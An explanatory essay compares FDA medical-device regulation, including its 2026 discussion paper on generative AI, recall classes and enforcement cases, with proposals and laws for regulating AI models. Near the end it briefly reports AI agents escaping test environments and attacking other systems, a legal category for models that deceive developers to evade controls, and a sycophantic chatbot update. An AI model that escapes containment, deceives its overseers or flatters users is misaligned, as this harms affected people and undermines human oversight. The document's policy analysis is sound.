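The FDA sets no numerical limit on risk, but researchers can derive one from patients' choices. They can ask people with a condition to choose between treatments that differ in benefit and risk, then work out the highest risk most of them would accept for a given benefit. The FDA considers such studies when a manufacturer submits them, and wants them to reflect patients who would refuse the device as well as those who would choose it.

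Suppose researchers describe an implant that halves chronic pain but can cause permanent nerve damage, and patients respond as follows (the figures are invented).

| Risk of nerve damage | Patients who would choose the implant |
|---|---|
| 1% | 80% |
| 2% | 65% |
| 4% | 50% |
| 8% | 25% |

The median patient would accept a risk of up to 4%. If 5 of 250 patients in a trial suffer nerve damage, the best estimate of the risk is 2%, but the 95% upper bound is about 4.2%, slightly over the limit. The FDA might ask for a larger trial, or approve the implant with a label that describes the risk so that cautious patients can decline it.

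A developer could run the same kind of survey for an AI model that gives medical advice, because the people who take the risk also receive the benefit. Such a survey would not work for a model that might help criminals attack a hospital's computers. The hospital's patients would bear much of the risk, and many of them would never have used the model or had a chance to refuse it. The developer could ask the model's users how much risk they would accept on the patients' behalf, but their answers would not replace the patients' own.

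### The FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content in response to open-ended requests. The paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The FDA does not address whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper describes. It invited comments until 19 October 2026.

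Formal rules may be years away. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued key guidance only years later, according to a client alert from the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Few if any such devices are in use. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) mentions one product, from the company UpDoc, that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Both can be true, since a cleared device may not be on sale. According to Innolitics, UpDoc's software talks with patients but follows a fixed protocol underneath, and a clinician supervises it.

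#### Two axes of risk

The FDA's proposed framework rates each software function on how independently it acts and on how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

| Activity | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Non-directive information | Gives information without pointing to an action, such as a score for the risk of heart disease |
| Action-directing information | Tells someone what to do, such as to seek emergency care |
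| Supervised action | Acts while a clinician supervises |
| Autonomous action | Acts without supervision |

The second scale can outweigh the first. In the FDA's examples, as Innolitics describes them, software that suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, but software that advises on adjusting insulin is high risk even though it only provides information. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

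A manufacturer could not lower a function's rating by adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction, because the FDA would judge the substance of the output. The rating could also rise if, over a long conversation, the software gradually moved from general information to telling the patient what to do. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for clinicians, since patients may be less able to recognize a bad answer. The FDA also treats unnecessary alarm as a safety problem. A chatbot that sent everyone with chest pain to hospital would miss no heart attacks but would fill emergency departments with people who did not need to be there.

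#### Whether probability and exposure play a part

Lenz compares the two axes to ISO 14971, which combines the probability and severity of harm. In this comparison, independence corresponds to probability, because an error is more likely to hurt someone when nobody checks the output.

The independence axis reflects how likely an error is to get through, but not how often the program makes one, and the probability of a patient being affected depends on both. Suppose a supervised program is wrong in 5% of cases and clinicians catch nine in ten of its errors. Wrong decisions then reach 0.5% of patients. An autonomous program that is wrong in 0.1% of cases, with nobody checking it, would affect a fifth as many patients but have the higher rating for independence.

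The other axis is what would follow if an output were incorrect. Starting from an error resembles the FDA's long-standing advice to assume that software will fail, and it is a sensible way to decide how much testing a product needs, since nobody knows the error rate before testing. The tests would then have to measure that rate, which is also needed to estimate the probability of harm.

Neither axis measures how many people are exposed. A program used in one rural clinic and a program with 50 million users would have the same position if they did the same job. This seems a real gap for setting the amount of evidence, because an undetected fault in the second program could hurt far more people before anyone corrected it. The FDA has asked for comments on the framework, and the expected number of users would be simple to add.

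#### Testing software like a doctor

Nobody can test an AI on every question a patient might ask, just as no medical school exam can cover every case a doctor will see. The FDA is considering a competency assessment that its press release describes as "inspired at a high level by how physicians are trained and evaluated". It would begin with laboratory benchmarks and continue with tests in clinical settings.

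Innolitics lists ten elements for the benchmarks. Three concern safety: recognizing emergencies, staying within the permitted scope, and expressing the right amount of uncertainty. Four cover clinical skill, including dose calculations and asking the right follow-up questions. Two concern whether the results generalize, for example to patients with different accents or to reworded questions. The last applies to software that carries out tasks in several steps, and includes stopping for human approval before doing anything irreversible. Refusing too many legitimate questions would count as a failure.

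The clinical tests come in five forms, roughly in order of how much they expose patients:

1. Running the software on records of past patients
2. Running it alongside real care without showing anyone its answers
3. Having actors play patients
4. Having clinicians judge its answers on real cases
5. Studying its effects on patients in a prospective study, which may be randomized

Not every device would need the fifth form. The second seems especially useful for AI because the software processes ordinary cases but cannot affect the patients. Measuring how often it misses rare emergencies would still require a lot of data. If one conversation in 50 involved an emergency, a hospital would need about 15,000 conversations to collect 300 emergencies. Even if the software recognized all 300, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be 1%.

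Many questions have no single correct answer, so the FDA suggests comparing the software with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. Digital Health Insights, a news site, questions how this standard would fit with legal liability and whether it would satisfy patients.

Another weakness of the comparison is that every copy of a program has the same blind spots. A licensing exam can tolerate some blind spots in doctors because they differ from one doctor to the next. Software could match the median doctor's error rate and still be a worse risk if its errors all fell on the same kind of patient.

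Lenz objects that the FDA does not discuss how to write design requirements for software whose outputs vary and which may change continuously. Manufacturers normally derive a product's pass marks from its design requirements, and Lenz thinks the question of how to write those requirements should arguably come before the discussion of tests.

#### Monitoring, foundation models and agents

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale if the manufacturer monitors the product closely afterwards. The manufacturer might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and look for declining performance.

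Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to manufacturers, strongly supports this. It argues that a premarket study measures one version of a model on one group of patients, can bankrupt a small company, and cannot find failures that appear only in use. These are good arguments for monitoring but weaker arguments for reducing premarket tests, because monitoring detects many faults only after patients have encountered them and can miss harm that happens after the conversation ends.

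It also takes a large sample. Suppose an update doubles the rate of wrong answers from 1% to 2%. If clinicians review 200 answers a week and raise an alarm at four or more errors, they have a 57% chance of detecting the change in a given week. If nothing has changed, they have a 14% chance of a false alarm each week. Reviewing 2,000 answers, with an alarm at 30 or more errors, would raise the chance of detection to about 95% and cut the chance of a false alarm to about 2%. Few small manufacturers could pay clinicians to read 2,000 answers every week, which is probably one reason the FDA asks whether other AI systems could do some of the supervision.

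Many of these devices will use a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company built and may update at any time. The FDA would require the manufacturer to test the finished product and does not propose to approve the foundation model separately. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file on the model's architecture, training data sources, known failures in healthcare and planned updates. Manufacturers could refer to this file in their own applications. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), submitting a file would not authorize the model for any medical use. The FDA recognizes that developers have limited incentive to disclose this information.

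The FDA also asks whether agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human review, need extra oversight. It proposes no separate framework for them, and Covington notes that some would not be medical devices.

Covington also finds that the FDA does not explain which generative AI functions count as devices, how much evidence it would expect at each position on its two scales, or how those positions correspond to Classes I, II and III. The last omission makes it hard to predict what the framework would change, because a device's class largely determines its route to market.

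Patients and clinicians had raised other concerns at an FDA advisory committee meeting in November 2024. Patients want to know when AI is used in their care, according to MedTech Dive, which describes how the patient advocate Grace Cordovano learned from a mammogram report that "enhanced breast cancer detection software" had examined the scan. The committee also wanted a central database where users could report errors, including biased or invented answers, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Disclosing the use of AI would help with error reporting too, since patients who do not know AI was used are unlikely to report its mistakes.

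### Requiring approval for frontier models

The FDA's paper concerns medical products. Some people want a similar system for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, whatever their use. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to create modern AI, called for one in a podcast on 6 October 2026. According to IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report, Hinton pointed out that a company must convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, which costs about a billion dollars. He thinks AI companies should face at least that requirement.

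Hinton's comparison was with drugs, which the FDA regulates more strictly than most devices. "FDA-style approval" usually means the demanding process for new drugs or the similar premarket approval (PMA) process for the riskiest devices, and neither process uses the three factors.

Shibu (2026), in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, raises the question of what an AI system would have to do to get approval. *Certified Safe* (2024) offers a detailed answer, modelled mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. It would cover any model whose training was due to use more than a set amount of computation:

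1. Before training, the developer would apply for permission, with a timeline, forecasts of the model's capabilities, and proof of its safety and security measures.
2. During training, the regulator would write the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one.
3. After training, the regulator would check the results and, if they were satisfactory, specify the conditions under which the developer could release the model.
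4. After release, the developer would have to maintain certain safeguards, and the regulator could order a recall.

The proposal gives a historical reason for requiring approval before release. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The antibiotic contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of a drug's safety before selling it.

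The company had run tests before the disaster, but not for toxicity. OpenAI made a similar mistake on a smaller scale when it released its sycophantic update without measuring sycophancy. An outside regulator might catch such an omission, but only if its own list of hazards included the one the company missed.

Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA's drug regulation, and Carson Ezell examined the same idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). *Certified Safe* recommends their paper as a more academic treatment. Whether approval would work for frontier models depends on several assumptions, and the FDA's experience supports some of them better than others.

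#### What the regulator would approve

An FDA reviewer judges a product for a stated use. The agency writes that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to Innolitics. A regulator approving a frontier model would instead have to judge the general model before anyone knew all its uses.

A supporter could reply that approval can specify forbidden outcomes instead of permitted uses. An aviation regulator does not know every route an aircraft will fly, but it can require the wings to withstand certain loads. An AI regulator could similarly require that a model not give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. This is a good answer for a short list of severe dangers, but it would not work for everyday advice, where the harm depends on who is asking and why.

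#### Whether tests can show that a model is safe

*Certified Safe* relies on testing, but two of the five main challenges it identifies are writing a complete and testable list of requirements and designing reliable experiments for each requirement. The FDA also accepts that benchmarks may not show how a medical device will perform in practice, even when the device has one purpose and clinicians can judge its answers. A frontier model has far more uses and may recognize that it is being tested.

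Approval could still be useful even if it doesn't prove that a model is safe. A regulator could refuse a model that failed a test, and treat a pass as limited evidence of safety. But the public might take "approved" to mean "safe", and trust the model more than the tests justify.

#### Who has to prove what

Many AI companies release a model after their own tests and fix problems as they appear. Hinton wants them to show someone else that a model is safe before they release it. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), another Chinese account of the interview, describes this as shifting the burden of proof from society to the developer. IT之家 also reports that OpenAI had held back what was then its newest model because tests raised doubts about whether it followed instructions and stayed within its permissions. OpenAI made that decision itself, and a less cautious company could have released a similar model.

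If the burden shifts, a regulator will sometimes block safe models because it cannot be sure they are safe. Suppose 1 of 20 models is dangerous, and the approval process blocks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. On average, it would block 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the models it blocked would be safe. The process is still worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 2.1 times as much damage as blocking a safe one. That condition is easy to meet if the danger is mass death, but much harder if it is a slightly higher rate of bad advice.

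Approval for release would not cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the OpenAI model mainly responsible for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. *Certified Safe* anticipated this problem and lists unauthorized internal use among its main challenges. This gap is a strong argument for the paper's proposal to require companies to get permission before training, although a regulator would still need a way to find out how a company was using a finished model.

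#### Cost and delay

*Certified Safe* estimates that the most capable models of 2024 cost over $100 million to train, and projects a cost of $1 billion by 2027. Spending Hinton's billion dollars on approval would have made a 2024 model cost about eleven times as much, and would double the projected cost of a 2027 model. The largest developers could probably afford it, but smaller competitors might not, so approval could protect the companies it was meant to restrain. However, Hinton's argument doesn't require spending exactly that sum. Much of the cost of testing a drug comes from trials on patients, while many tests of AI models need only computers and expert graders.

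Time may be the greater problem, because the FDA has 6 to 10 months to review a new drug application and developers may update a model several times in that period. *Certified Safe* would have the regulator work alongside the developer during training, which would shorten the wait at the end. It would also exempt models below the computation threshold, which would keep the number of reviews small.

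That exemption could become a weakness as training methods improve. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that requires 10²⁶ operations today would require about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. A threshold of 10²⁶ would then exempt a model with the same dangerous abilities. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that a computation threshold may be inadequate and calls for research on better ways to select models for review.

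### Releasing a model in stages

The MHRA, the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices, could authorize medical AI in stages under a recommendation published in September 2026 by its *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight restrictions, and the MHRA would grant fuller authorization once the model had been shown to work well in practice. The government's announcement, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, compares the staged authorization to the L-plates that learner drivers display.

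The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations on 6 October (Robinson, 2026, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*). Henrietta Hughes, the commission's deputy chair, is a family doctor and England's Patient Safety Commissioner. She told Healthcare Management that patients had asked to know when clinicians are using AI, for AI to support clinicians instead of replacing them, and for clear accountability. A staged release meets some of these requests, because a clinician stays involved while the evidence is limited.

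Staged release lets a regulator control how many people are exposed. Suppose no serious harm appears in a trial of 300 patients. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the risk is 1%. If the regulator then allows ten times as many patients at each stage as at the one before, and still no serious harm appears, the bound falls almost as fast as the number of patients grows.

| Stage | Patients in the stage | Upper bound on risk beforehand | Upper bound on expected number harmed |
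|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,000 | 1% | 30 |
| Second | 30,000 | 0.09% | 27 |
| Third | 300,000 | 0.009% | 27 |

Releasing the model to all 333,000 patients immediately after the trial would put the upper bound on the number of people harmed at 3,330. Releasing it in stages keeps that bound at about 30 per stage, and the regulator can stop if anyone is seriously hurt. Before release, the number of people exposed is most useful when applied this way, because the regulator only has to limit it.

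The calculation assumes that harms appear before the next stage begins, that someone notices them, that the model does not change in between, and that later patients resemble earlier ones. The commission suggests starting with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI, according to HTN, a British health technology news site. That is prudent, but well-prepared hospitals may catch mistakes that others would miss, so early results could look better than later ones.

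For frontier models, staged release suits harms that affect users one at a time, such as bad medical advice. It offers much less protection against misuse, because a single criminal among the first 3,000 users could harm thousands of people outside the trial. A developer worried about misuse would have to consider who the first users are, because 3,000 hospital staff with verified identities would be a much safer group than 3,000 anonymous accounts.

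## Choosing an enforcement action, for devices and for AI

When a product on sale turns out to be faulty, a regulator can leave it alone, require a correction, restrict its use or remove it. The three factors help the FDA judge how much risk the fault adds, but they do not determine which of these actions it takes. Under its 2016 guidance, the FDA assesses a device's benefits, then its risks, and then other considerations such as the quality of the evidence and the manufacturer's record.

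### What the FDA considers besides risk

The FDA judges a device's benefit by how much it helps patients, how likely it is to help them, how long the effect lasts and how much patients value it. This assessment can change after approval, for example if a device approved on six months of evidence turns out to work for much longer, or if surgeons find new uses for a tool. However, Gadiock and Ravitz warn manufacturers that citing unapproved uses in defence of a device can backfire.

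The alternatives to a device can matter as much as its benefit. Gadiock and Ravitz point out that an alternative may be a competitor's device, a drug, or no treatment. If patients have nothing else as good, the FDA may tolerate a violation for a long time. Mullen notes that under consent decrees, which are court-approved settlements, the agency commonly lets companies keep selling devices it considers medically necessary. When the FDA decided in 2015 that automated external defibrillators needed premarket approval, it gave manufacturers a transition plan with stages of up to five years.

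The FDA considers uncertainty separately, looking at how large the studies were and whether their patients resemble the people who use the device. It also judges whether a risk is acceptable only after accounting for mitigation, such as new instructions or training. A low likelihood of harm may therefore describe the device with those measures in place rather than as the manufacturer first sold it.

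Detectability affects how many people a fault reaches. If nurses notice nine in ten faulty pumps before connecting them, only a tenth as many patients are exposed. But a detected fault can still cause harm, as when a mislabelled implant delays surgery.

The FDA's worksheet also covers whether inspectors found the same violation in the past two, five or ten years, and whether the company reported harm quickly. This history helps the FDA judge whether the company will fix the problem without being forced to and how far to trust its figures, although it doesn't change how dangerous the device is today.

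### The general rule

The guidance contains one general rule, which differs slightly depending on whether the decision is likely to affect the supply of the device.

| | High benefit, little risk | Low benefit, high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions likely to affect supply | The FDA may be more likely to keep the device available during a long-term fix, if patients have no suitable alternative | The FDA would be more likely to limit availability |
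| Other compliance decisions | The FDA may work with the manufacturer without formal action | The FDA would likely take formal action |

Ferriter put the rule into a similar table for the FDA's webinar, but shortened the top-left entry to "Ensure patients have access to the device". The shorter version leaves out the condition about alternatives and makes the rule sound firmer than it is.

The rule does not cover devices with high benefit and high risk, or with low benefit and low risk, but the FDA's cases give some idea of how it handles them. The radiation therapy device had a high benefit and an increased risk for some patients, and the FDA accepted a warning aimed at those patients. The aesthetic device had a low benefit and an apparently low risk, and the decision depended on how little the FDA knew.

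### Health hazard evaluations and recall classes

A correction or removal counts as a recall only if the product breaks the law and the FDA would otherwise take legal action. The agency then evaluates the health hazard. RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices* explains that an FDA physician may begin by collecting complaints and reports of adverse events and other problems.

The July 2021 version of the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* gives a committee two working days to complete the evaluation, or five if the product is no longer in distribution. The agency's recall staff then normally classify the recall within another two days. If the FDA has already evaluated a nearly identical defect, it can reuse that evaluation. If new data keep arriving, the committee is supposed to meet at least every two weeks to reconsider.

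Federal regulations, reproduced in FindLaw's *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification*, list six considerations for evaluating a health hazard. They include the hazard's seriousness, likelihood and consequences, and the danger to particular groups, such as children and surgical patients. They do not include the total number of people exposed. That number has more influence on the recall strategy, for which staff consider how widely the company distributed the product and how much remains unused.

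The evaluation places the recall in one of three classes, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) defines by the probability and severity of harm. The last column gives the FDA manual's general guide to how far down the supply chain a recall may extend.

| Class | Likely consequence of using the product | Recall may extend to |
|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of death or serious harm | Consumers or users |
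| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm | Retailers |
| III | Harm is unlikely | Wholesalers |

The regulation does not define "reasonable probability" or "remote" numerically. The recall class also does not determine whether a product stays on the market. The FDA put both the implant recall and the pregnancy test recall in Class II, but it left the implant in use and agreed that retailers should discard the affected tests.

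### What decided four of the FDA's cases

| Device | Benefit | Added risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coated implant | High | Low | New labelling, and the implant stayed in use |
| Pregnancy test | Low for the faulty lots | Moderate in clinics | Removal of the faulty lots |
| Aesthetic device | Low | Apparently low, but uncertain | Warning letter and further investigation |
| Spinal fixation system | High | Low | Meeting with the manufacturer |

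The implant stayed in use mainly because patients had no comparable treatment. The manufacturer also gave the FDA detailed information about the malfunction and how surgeons could manage it. A representative sample of patients generally still wanted the implant after hearing about the increased risk. Few companies could produce such evidence during a recall, so Gadiock and Ravitz advise them to develop and validate their survey methods beforehand.

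A rough calculation shows why the FDA did not need a precise estimate of the risk. Suppose 5% of patients would get a blood clot without the coating, and the coating prevents 80% of those clots. Among 500 patients, it would prevent 20 clots. The upper bound worked out earlier for 500 patients was an average of 0.5 serious injuries. Even if the true average were ten times that bound, the implant would prevent four clots for every serious injury it caused.

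The decision about the pregnancy test needed even less arithmetic. Shops sold many similar tests with no known fault, and people using the faulty ones at home were unlikely to notice the problem. Removal was the only remedy the manufacturer could offer. When an equally good product without the fault is readily available, even a small added risk is enough reason to remove the faulty one.

The aesthetic device and the spinal system make the most useful comparison, because inspectors had found unevaluated complaints at both companies and the FDA provisionally rated the added risk as low for each. The FDA responded differently to the two because of other information it had. The aesthetic company had repeated some earlier violations and ignored the inspectors' findings, so the FDA doubted that anything less than a warning letter would work. It also expected little harm to patients if the letter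 discouraged them from using the device, since they could choose similar products, which they tended to prefer.

The spinal company had no history of violations and had begun to correct the problems. Patients also strongly preferred its system because recovery was faster and less painful. The FDA had already decided that the violations did not justify a warning letter, so it chose between a milder "untitled letter" and a less formal approach. It decided on a meeting as the most efficient way to get the company to comply.

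None of these decisions depended on a computed number, even for the implant, where the FDA had the counts to calculate one. The cases are illustrative and some are hypothetical, so they are better evidence of how the FDA says it reasons than of what it usually does. Mullen had asked for many more examples, especially of cases in which the agency chose not to act, because outsiders can read published warning letters but rarely learn when the FDA decided not to send one.

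### Inspections since February 2026

The FDA's current inspection program, *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), links the 2016 guidance to specific enforcement actions. An inspection results in no action, voluntary action by the company, or official action by the FDA. The company has 15 business days to send its plan for correcting any problems, and the FDA considers reasonable voluntary efforts before it acts.

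If voluntary correction is not enough, the available actions include:

- **Advisory:** an untitled letter or a warning letter, which is the FDA's main way of notifying companies of violations
- **Administrative:** fines, temporary detention of devices, or an order to notify users, repair the product or recall it
- **Judicial:** seizure of the product, an injunction or prosecution

When choosing an enforcement action, staff consider how likely nonconforming products are to be released and harm "a significant and/or at-risk population". These considerations are similar to the three factors of device malfunction, patient harm and number of patients exposed. Under the program, staff should also use the 2016 guidance when appropriate. This instruction is the clearest evidence that the guidance is still in use.

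The quality regulation that took effect on 2 February 2026, the same day as the program, lets the FDA read a company's internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old regulation had exempted. According to *Understanding FDA’s Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR* (Mullen and Baumhardt, 2026), inspectors look at incident reports, complaints and recalls for similar products before they arrive, and now start the inspection with the company's risk management file. They then examine six areas of the quality system instead of four, with new headings for change control and for outsourcing and purchasing.

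Starting with the risk file makes it easier to check a company's estimates. If the company estimated one failure in 10,000 uses in the file and complaints suggest one in 1,000, an inspector can ask why nobody updated it. Under the program, failing to investigate a problem because the company underestimated the risk or used outdated risk information is a serious deficiency that can lead to official action.

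Mullen and Baumhardt wonder whether companies will put less detail in their internal audits now that the FDA can read them. In their view, the new approach is not a huge departure from the old one, but it does put the risk of the device first.

### Correcting and withdrawing an AI model

Most of the FDA's remedies have an equivalent for AI models that run on the developer's own computers.

| Remedy for a device | Equivalent for an AI model | Main weakness |
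|---|---|---|
| Correction | A patch, such as new standing instructions, a filter or further training | It may fail on reworded prompts or cause new faults |
| Removal | Rollback to an earlier version, or shutdown | The earlier version has faults of its own |
| Conditions on continued use | Access only for verified users, or fewer tools for the model | It shuts out legitimate users, and identity checks can fail |
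| Warning to users | A public notice, or a message to the people affected | It helps only if users know what to do differently |

Rollback is faster and cheaper than removing a device, but it is not always safer than leaving the new version in use. Suppose a new version of a chatbot has a fault that harms 20 users a week, and the developer needs two weeks to fix it. Rolling back would reduce the number harmed during those two weeks from 40 to 10 if the old version harmed 5 users a week, but would increase it to 100 if the old version harmed 50. The developer therefore has to know how often each version harms users.

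OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o resembled the pregnancy test in that a good substitute, the previous version, was available and a flattered user might well not notice the fault. OpenAI tried a correction and then removed the update, all within about five days. The FDA's manual allows around four working days just to evaluate and classify a recall. For faults like this, a regulator would often finish classifying the problem after the developer had dealt with it. The regulator could still check whether the remedy worked and whether users needed a warning.

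A chatbot that many people turn to in a crisis is more like the implant. If they have no one else to talk to at the time, switching it off could hurt more of them than its poor replies do, so correcting it and monitoring it closely would make more sense. As with the aesthetic device, a regulator could reasonably take formal action against a developer that had never searched its logs, without first proving that the harm was common.

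#### Released weights

A developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot roll back the copies people have downloaded. It can only stop offering the file, publish a warning, release a corrected version and ask other websites to take down their copies.

During a device recall, the company checks that every customer at the chosen level of the supply chain has received the notice and acted on it. Nobody has a list of everyone who holds a copy of a downloaded model, so no one can run the same check. Suppose 100,000 people have copies and 95% of them switch to the corrected version. This might prevent about 95% of the harm if the fault causes accidents, but very little if it helps criminals, because the criminals would be among the 5,000 who kept the old version.

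Some devices are almost as hard to withdraw as released model weights. Removing a faulty implant may be more dangerous than the fault, so doctors may monitor the patient instead. The equivalent for released weights is to protect the likely targets, for instance by repairing the software flaws that the model can exploit.

### What the AI laws count

Several laws now require large AI developers to manage risks or report incidents, but they measure harm very differently from the FDA.

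| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | General-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Without undue delay, for models with systemic risk |
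| Damage threshold | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | Same | No number, and one death can count as a serious incident |
| Likelihood | The risk must be "foreseeable and material" | Same | Part of the Act's definition of risk |
| Number of people exposed | Not counted | Not counted | Helps decide which models pose systemic risk |
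| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The California and New York laws are similar because New York amended its own. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier version with a threshold of 100 deaths. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York now uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. Both states place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that California's law covers about five to eight companies.

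#### Likelihood as a word

Neither state puts a number on likelihood. New York's earlier bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The phrase "foreseeable and material" covers more, since a developer may foresee a disaster that has a 1 in 1,000 chance and so isn't probable. Regulators and courts will have to decide how small a risk can be and still count as material.

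The figure of 50 people measures severity, meaning how many people one incident might kill or seriously injure, rather than exposure, meaning how many people use the model. Suppose one model has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that kills 60 people, and another kills 40 people a year through separate pieces of bad advice. The expected number of deaths is 0.6 a year for the first model and 40 for the second, but only the first could pose a catastrophic risk under either law.

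The law also limits how the harm can happen. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, the incident must involve a model doing one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Bad medical advice is not on the list. The three factors work best for frequent harms that affect one person at a time, where a regulator could estimate them, but the state laws leave out most of these cases.

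Both states do share the FDA's interest in *additional* risk. The text published by the New York State Senate excludes information that is already public in a similar form and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) also comes close to the idea of exposure. Its statement of intent says safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but does not itself require them to count the people exposed.

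#### Duties that do not depend on an incident

Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risk. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the framework includes their approach to risk thresholds. Since the developer chooses the thresholds, a cautious company may hold itself to a stricter standard than a careless one. ISO 14971 likewise lets device manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the FDA can disagree with the result and act against the product.

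Illinois has gone further on verification with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The requirement applies based on the kind of company, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The audits therefore resemble routine FDA inspections, except that private auditors conduct them.

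The European Commission has the strongest powers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers* (2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model directly and restrict its access to the EU market. The EU AI Act defines risk much as ISO 14971 does, by the likelihood and severity of harm, and its test for systemic risk includes the number of users. However, the Act does not combine these factors into a calculation.

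### Current action against AI developers

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, but it still has to prove this.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December that Reuters summarized. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other systems. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) that the Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption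 covers such tests. US device law does not have the same gap, because a company needs the FDA's permission before testing a high-risk device on patients.

The attack on Hugging Face also fits poorly into the state reporting rules. Several incident types in those rules require death or injury, but the attack exposed data and credentials. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes one type that does not require injury, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. There is an exception for evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could exploit software flaws, not whether they would escape, so lawyers could argue about whether the exception applies.

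In an FDA-style assessment, the number of people exposed would be hard to establish, as it was for Hugging Face itself. A regulator could still ask whether OpenAI had ignored earlier warnings, whether it had since repaired its test environment, and what the public would lose if it suspended similar tests. In the FDA's cases, such answers mattered more than the estimate of likelihood.

### Who has the data and who can act

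The FDA receives incident reports, can read a company's complaint files and can order a recall. For AI, different organizations hold this information and these powers.

Developers have the data on use and failures and can withdraw a hosted model within hours, but they lose money and reputation if they find a serious fault. Hospitals, police forces and victims know more about the harm but usually cannot link it to a particular model.

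State agencies will receive only a small part of this information. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists what an incident report in New York must contain: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to report how many people were using the model, how often the fault occurs or how many people it harmed, so an official could not estimate any of these three factors unless the developer volunteered more.

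New York also requires large developers to send a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. This improves on counting customers, which would have missed the risk behind the Hugging Face attack. The law exempts the summaries from public disclosure, which may make companies more candid than device manufacturers will be in audits that the FDA can read. The exemption also means that outside researchers will have to rely on an anonymized annual report, starting in 2028.

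New York and California also divide the power to act. In New York, according to Davis Polk, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will enforce some duties and the Attorney General will enforce others. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and the Attorney General brings the lawsuits. The main penalty in both states is a fine, and neither law gives an agency the FDA's power to order a recall. The heaviest duties apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million a year, and a $1 million fine is small for a company of that size.

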